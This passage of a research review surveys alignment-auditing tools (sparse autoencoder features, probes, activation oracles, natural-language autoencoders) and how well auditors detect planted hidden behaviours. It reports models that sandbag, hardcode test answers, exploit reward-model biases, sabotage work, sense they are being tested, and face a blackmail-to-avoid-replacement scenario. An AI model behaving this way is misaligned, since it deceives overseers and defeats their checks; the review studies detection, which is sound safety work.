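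They chose 0.4 by testing which threshold left the most useful evidence about behaviours they already knew in the 12 development models. An auditor facing an unknown fault can't tune a filter this way. A filter that looks for a common theme could also discard important evidence. In the earlier example of a model that gives bad advice to one insurer's patients, the insurer's name might be the only odd feature among fifty unrelated ones, and the filter could remove that token as noise.

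### Having the evidence and missing the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool by itself before running the agent. One language model was told the hidden behaviour and judged whether the tool's outputs pointed towards it. Another tried to name the behaviour from the outputs alone. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

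The simplest explanation is that the agent didn't use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Software can largely fix this, as the helper model did.

Distraction is harder to fix. In one setting, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated tester, had already held with the target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone hardly ever raised. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone, although they did better on some behaviours. With honesty steering, target models often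 admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up the false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%.

The last explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model hardcodes answers to pass programming tests it can't solve properly. Its SAE list contained a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The same thing happened with written evidence. Petri's summaries of another model plainly described enthusiasm that grew as the conversation went on, but the agent reported flattery.

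People who claim that an interpretability tool "reveals" a hidden behaviour usually already know what the behaviour is, and this should affect how readers interpret the claim. For example, a feature labelled "input/output format specifications" looks like a clue to someone who knows about the hardcoded tests, but otherwise it looks like an ordinary feature of a model that writes code.

### When a model's explanation is true, false or missing

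White-box tools sometimes get credit for finding what an auditor could have learned just by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how the models were trained to explain their decisions. They fine-tuned 720 small models, based on Google's Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, price, colour and other details. Each model's decisions followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain the rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third had no training in explanations.

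An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one tool for those same ten cases. GPT-5.1 wrote down what it thought the rule was, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The figures are the percentages of decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of about two points:

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
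|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it didn't, gradients and relevance patching added roughly 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how much the model's decision would shift if each fact in the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

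The tools that worked need access to the model's internals, but they show only one number for each fact in the input, or ten numbers per case. They don't display the model's parts, so their output is more like the token heatmap in the ELIA study than a unit-level or component-level view.

Shorter output does not seem to fully explain the advantage, because the tools also differed when Zhong and colleagues examined their signals directly, without an agent. They analysed what made the importance scores that each tool gave the facts vary. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether the hidden rule used the fact. For the logit lens, 47% depended on which fact it was, and only about 2% on whether the rule used it. SAE scores separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than chance. A model that reads a car's price has to represent it whether or not it affects the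 decision, so an active price feature is weak evidence that the rule uses price.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the ten decisions already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For someone who makes the best possible use of the evidence,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

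The term I is the information W adds about the decision once everything else is known. Accuracy can't rise if W adds nothing, and it can rise by at most 10 percentage points if W adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information).

Real readers don't make the best possible use of evidence, as Pando demonstrates. A simple program without access to the model's internals searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. It scored close to relevance patching when explanations were false. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rule would take, but its score means that GPT-5.1 left some of the black-box evidence unused. Some of an internal tool's apparent benefit may therefore come from helping the auditor use evidence they already have.

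The gains are modest partly because the agent must find a cut-off, such as a price of $40,000, as well as the relevant facts. Without a trained explanation, relevance patching raised the score for naming the relevant facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but the agent still had to infer the cut-off from ten examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching was ahead by about 10 points, so internal evidence helped most when other evidence was scarce. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent search for a better method for about 25 hours. It tried 78 variants, including more uses of SAE features and attention weights, and found only small improvements.

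Pando's rules are artificial, and its models are tiny. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. Agents had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents given SAE features or written descriptions of activations as well as the transcript did no better than agents given only the transcript. This held with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's agent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

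### How much of the model a lie detector needs

Probes avoid the problem of forming a hypothesis, because their makers have already chosen what to look for. A developer might reasonably ask how much of the model it has to open up for a probe to work. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four open language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and varied how far inside each model the probes could read. They started with the text of the reply, then added a summary of the model's word probabilities, and then added hidden layers one at a time, starting near the output.

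Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.92 when trained on 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. A probe with no hidden layer scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000. The pattern was weaker for one model, Mistral, where deeper layers kept raising the score.

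This is encouraging for limited access, but only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive the user. On other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these, models chose a wrong answer when the user's request suggested harmful intent, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, probably because they became more closely fitted to the original kind. By definition, nobody has labelled examples of a hidden behaviour, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to how much a probe might help when the fault is unknown.

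Some audits need more than one layer. Goyal and colleagues also trained small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no prediction could detect the swap no better than chance. Seeing the layer nearest the output helped, and adding the layer nearest the input, which may preserve more of what the model was given, helped about as much again. Internal access made little difference when measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, where more queries mattered most.

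A developer could also run the probe and give the auditor only the score, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer's account of which layer the probe read and how it was trained.

### What helped teams of people

A few human teams have played these games too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team five models, some of which were *sandbagging*, meaning they performed below their real ability on certain tests. Evidence from further training helped the team most. Training on one correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some sound models, which caused false alarms. Probes for deception were more useful than reading transcripts. They gave a correct signal on one sandbagging model but also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the team found the scores hard to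 interpret, calibrate and trust. Transcripts misled the team, because sound models with odd habits looked suspicious and the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. The team classified one of the five models correctly before it could use training and two afterwards.

SAE features did better in a game with a different kind of secret. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it had learned that *reward models* favour. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.) The model had read invented documents claiming, for example, that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them, so it added chocolate to recipes. Four teams investigated:

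| Team | Could use | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals with SAEs, training data | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model internals with SAEs, training data | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, no SAEs | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Chat-style access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE features that were active at the full stop. The researcher went through almost 200 features before reaching one about biases in reward models. That feature would have turned up much sooner at the word "behaviors", so the choice of token mattered more here than the level of detail.

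It's hard to say how much the SAE contributed to this success. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary text search of the training data, which requires no access to the model, ranked one of the invented documents 20th when given the same sentence. But SAE features also worked in cases where the search failed, such as when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour rather than a description of it. Team 4 had neither the training data nor the internals, so its failure can't be attributed to the lack of either one alone.

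### Do results from AI agents carry over to people?

Results from agents carry over best to people when a tool failed because its output lacked the information. In Pando, the SAE scores didn't distinguish facts that mattered from facts that didn't, so a person reading them couldn't have told the facts apart either. But this result is specific to the SAEs tested. Zhong and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used SAEs that other groups had trained on the original models, before anyone planted a behaviour. The SAEs in the reward-model game were trained on data that included the invented documents, so they could learn a feature for the secret. An agent might therefore do well with better SAEs, while a person using AuditBench's might do no better than the agent did.

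People could plausibly find evidence that an agent had access to but missed. Few agents would have kept going through 200 features. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave agents chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and tested them on the reward-model game. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time, whereas all three human teams with access to the training data succeeded. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea and to lose track during long investigations. The researchers say these weaknesses limit what the results can tell us about which tools would help people. On this game, at least, both people and agents benefited from SAE features and searches of the training data.

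People can also notice evidence that a summary leaves out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had an auditing agent test five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic's work. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. Averaging over thousands of conversations had hidden clues that appeared in single ones. The transcripts recorded behaviour rather than internals, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment, but a display that averages probe scores can hide evidence in the same way.

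There are reasons to expect people to do worse as well. Agents read quickly, so if a long feature list distracts an agent, it will probably distract a person who needs hours to read it. In the apartment experiments, just three extra numbers on the screen distracted people in a similar way. People are also not necessarily better at interpreting features. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, expert researchers' explanations of SAE features scored 58%, compared with 82% for an AI agent's and 84% for an automated program's.

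The ranking of the tools could even change if the auditor were a person rather than an agent. In AuditBench, one call to a helper tool can return 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, or almost 10,000 words in total. The agent reads this almost instantly, while a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 40 minutes. Part of the black-box tools' lead depends on the auditor being able to read that much text, so a person with limited time might get further with a good list of features.

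Testing this on people would be practical only for large effects. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference would need about 850 human audits with the tool and 850 without to detect an improvement from 40.2% to 46.9%. It would need about 15 of each to detect an improvement as large as the one from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

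## Can a written description of activations replace the lower-level views?

Activation oracles describe a model's activations in ordinary English, so anyone can read their output, and they were among the more useful white-box tools in AuditBench. If the descriptions were reliable, an auditor could skip the feature lists and circuit graphs, and there would be little need to decide how much detail to show.

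### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four language models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Each oracle is a copy of the model under audit with some extra training. To use one, an auditor runs the model on a prompt and saves its activations from one layer. The auditor then gives the oracle a question with some placeholder tokens in front, such as "? ? ? Is this review positive?" As the oracle processes each placeholder, a program adds one saved list of activations, v, to the oracle's own activations, h, just after its second layer:

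new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so the added term is always as long as h, whichever layer v came from. The oracle isn't given the original prompt, so any information it has about that prompt has to come from v.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations. The researchers knew the right answer to each example because they had the text.

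When tested on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. This is impressive because the oracle had trained only on the original model, before that model was given a secret. But oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence. An auditor also can't trace an answer back to the computation behind it.

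An oracle might also just be recovering the prompt, which the auditor already has. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They taught models facts about invented people, then gave describers the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Earlier describers did barely better than chance. On a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues got about 14% of the facts right with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, so oracles can read some information that isn't in the prompt, but not reliably.

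### Rebuilding activations from text

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for most of what activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without one. A *natural-language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two models that start as copies of the audited one. The *verbalizer* reads the activations at one token, h, and writes a description, z. The *reconstructor* sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average squared error:

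loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activations. The researchers' NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary fitting. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training favours the ones that lead to better reconstructions. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading each text would be thinking about.

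An NLA is not given a question, so the wording of a question can't bias its description. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that sound likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10 points.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

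Suppose the verbalizer writes "Spain" whenever the activations represent Portugal, and vice versa. Once the reconstructor has learned the swap, it can rebuild both sets of activations perfectly from descriptions that are always wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. The verbalizer also isn't penalized for false details that the reconstructor ignores, except that they take up space.

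*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that comes close to the Spain example. Its authors trained two NLAs on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had made false on purpose:

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 7.6% |
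| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two scores are nearly the same, although one NLA was almost never right. Training removed content that carried no information, but false claims remained. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The false claims may have remained because they still varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could use. Both NLAs also tended to quote the last token correctly, which may account for much of their scores.

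In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions with false alternatives. This noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, but that figure understates how many claims matter because the test isn't very sensitive. In artificial settings where the truth was known, Dingeto also found private codes like the Spain swap in all five standard training runs.

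Larger NLAs make fewer errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that 64% of claims about the theme of the text are true, compared with 28% of claims that name something in it and 24% of claims that give a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. But these figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and there are no such figures for claims about what the model was thinking.

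More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that some kinds of information, such as how a model solved a maths problem, became rarer in the descriptions late in training even as reconstruction improved. They had more success with a short final phase that used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead trained the reconstructor to model all the activations that would fit a description, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

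### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and in one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they later found such examples in the data.

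The audit also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested, since a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and did not mention a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

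Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed when the model's beliefs should have changed. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description indicated that the model believed it was being tested.

- **Tests against ordinary use.** They flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The flagged share was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test itself.
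- **Steering.** Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the share on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it.
- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The first and third checks are more convincing than steering. Steering adds a testing-related signal, so it shows that the NLA can detect such a signal but not that the signal was there before steering.

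The percentages mean little, because checking more tokens per transcript would raise them. The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Random sampling often skipped the few tokens where the model voiced it, and even the descriptions of adjacent tokens didn't mention it.

The researchers also returned to the auditing game in which a model exploits the supposed biases of reward models. This time the NLA and the SAE trained only on general text, without the invented documents. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause:

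| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent could find the cause | No reliable improvement |
| The early training text, including the invented documents | No benefit, as searching worked well alone | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Found the cause more often | No reliable improvement |

This result is the strongest evidence for using descriptions over features, because an SAE without the right training data has no feature for the secret, while an NLA can describe it by combining existing words. But the NLA had an advantage in that it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents. It also helped the agent explain odd behaviours more than discover them, since the number found did not significantly increase.

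### Predicting the effect of an edit

The auditing game used a planted secret. To test the same tools on behaviour that nobody planted, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the system behind *Would This Change Your Answer?*

CHIVE first collects 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The investigator then edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and counts how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the right answer is 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled Gemma, which made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies to the original prompt but in 1 of 30 when the investigator changed only those names,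 to "a" and "b".

The investigator's written explanation could be wrong, so the ground truth is only whether an edit changed the behaviour. An edit counts as mattering if it changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change is at most 15. The researchers leave out edits in between. The edits that didn't matter are good decoys because the investigator had thought them worth trying.

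Another AI agent then reads one transcript and estimates the probability that a given edit matters. It can work from the transcript alone or also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The figures below are AUROC scores for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts (guessing would score 0.5):

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
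| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE features | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same with a second audited model, with more or fewer tool calls, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve the instructions.

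The tools did influence the agents' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 correctly recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, but its false-alarm rate also fell, from 26% to 19%. The descriptions made it more likely to predict that an edit would change nothing, but no better at telling which edits mattered. Only 3 of 479 edits that mattered had descriptions explicitly identifying the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour. Vaguer hints were common, but nearly all repeated what was already in the transcript.

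### Why planted behaviours favour these tools

A model with a secret word represents that word even when the conversation never mentions it. Anything in a description that has no source in the prompt is therefore a clue, and an auditor can find it without understanding how it affects the model. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was in the prompt. A description of the model "generating a random integer between min and max" is correct, but so are the other descriptions of the prompt's contents, and the auditor still has to work out which part caused the mistake.

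The two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover a behaviour, whereas in CHIVE it receives both the behaviour and a possible cause and has to judge whether they are connected, which is closer to verification. So an NLA could be a good source of leads and still do badly on CHIVE.

Karvonen and colleagues also question the value of the leads. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the switch to Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes without seeing descriptions of activations. For every behaviour, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This is a fair challenge to claims that only an NLA could have suggested these causes. However, Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote their summaries, and an auditor would still have to check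 all three guesses.

CHIVE is a limited guide to audits because its behaviours are mostly simple and it includes only those that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anthropic often uses NLAs to investigate what a model believed, such as whether it thought it was allowed to get around a permission check. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this belief is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without it. That is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and they treat such claims as suggestive until someone tests them.

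### Training a model to explain itself

A model might learn to report causes if its training rewarded that. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model and then trained it to predict the results. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: B", and had to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. After training, it was exactly right 83% of the time, up from 9%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58%. In a second task, which involved replacing some of Qwen's activations, Qwen scored 64% and Llama 54%. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has some access to its own workings that another model lacks.

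CHIVE's researchers could not confirm this with more varied behaviour. They trained each of the same two models to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour and the other's, and neither was better at predicting itself. Training helped a good deal, but only brought the models to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. The advantage may be limited to narrow tasks, or may take more data to appear in broad ones. Li and colleagues themselves say that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

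### What a description covers

An NLA description usually covers only one token at one layer, though it can look like a summary of what the model is thinking. The choice of token and layer can determine what an auditor finds. In the reward-model game, an NLA description from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias. A description from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the idea that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that some models' secret words were easier to recover from early layers than from the layer on which they had trained their NLA. They got better results by giving the NLA 28 layers at once, but then a reader can't tell which layer a claim came from.

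Bazzani and Mossing also averaged the activations over several tokens before describing them, to cover long transcripts with less compute. Secret words became harder to recover as the window grew, because the signal was strongest at a single token. When a model had made up a fact, wider windows worked better, until they extended beyond the made-up passage. Auditors can't know which width will reveal a fault if they don't know what the fault is.

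A written description can also cover the difference between two models' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions that each had a secret word. Descriptions of the differences recovered most of the words. This is a good way to audit a change to a model, but it requires the earlier model.

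Descriptions don't save much reading either. An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes. Describing a 500-token reply at one layer therefore produces 250,000 tokens, which would take more than twelve hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading the 50 most active SAE features at each token would take less than seven hours.

### Checking a description

One of CHIVE's cases shows how an auditor can test a description by editing the prompt. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma had several lookup tools, and it requested the goals of a channel called "xqc". The NLA descriptions at those tokens repeatedly mentioned examples of famous streamers. It is plausible that Gemma chose the channel as such an example, because xQc is a famous streamer and the theme recurs across tokens, which is what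 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for.

Gemma may instead have copied "xqc" from the prompt, where the name appears once as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing only that default, to "testchannel_abc123", would test this. Gemma should stop choosing xqc if it was copying, but should often still choose it if the name came from an association with famous streamers.

It stopped after the edit. The agent that had read only the transcript had given a 56% probability that this edit would matter, and the agent with the NLA had given 32%. The description had made a wrong explanation more convincing, and the error was exposed by an edit that requires no access to the model's internals.

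Some descriptions concern things that no word in the prompt supplies. One prompt gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". NLA descriptions at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by steering. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference, Δ, at that one token:

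new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. The model now ended its second line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

Adding "mouse" might just make a model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned anything. A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions promised a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it had before, and more often than it did with a random change of the same kind, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

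Steering can show that part of a description matters, but not how the model weighs one source of information against another. In another case from the audit, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To check, the researchers drew an attribution graph. It showed that a feature for "ends in 91", active since the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the calculator's result.
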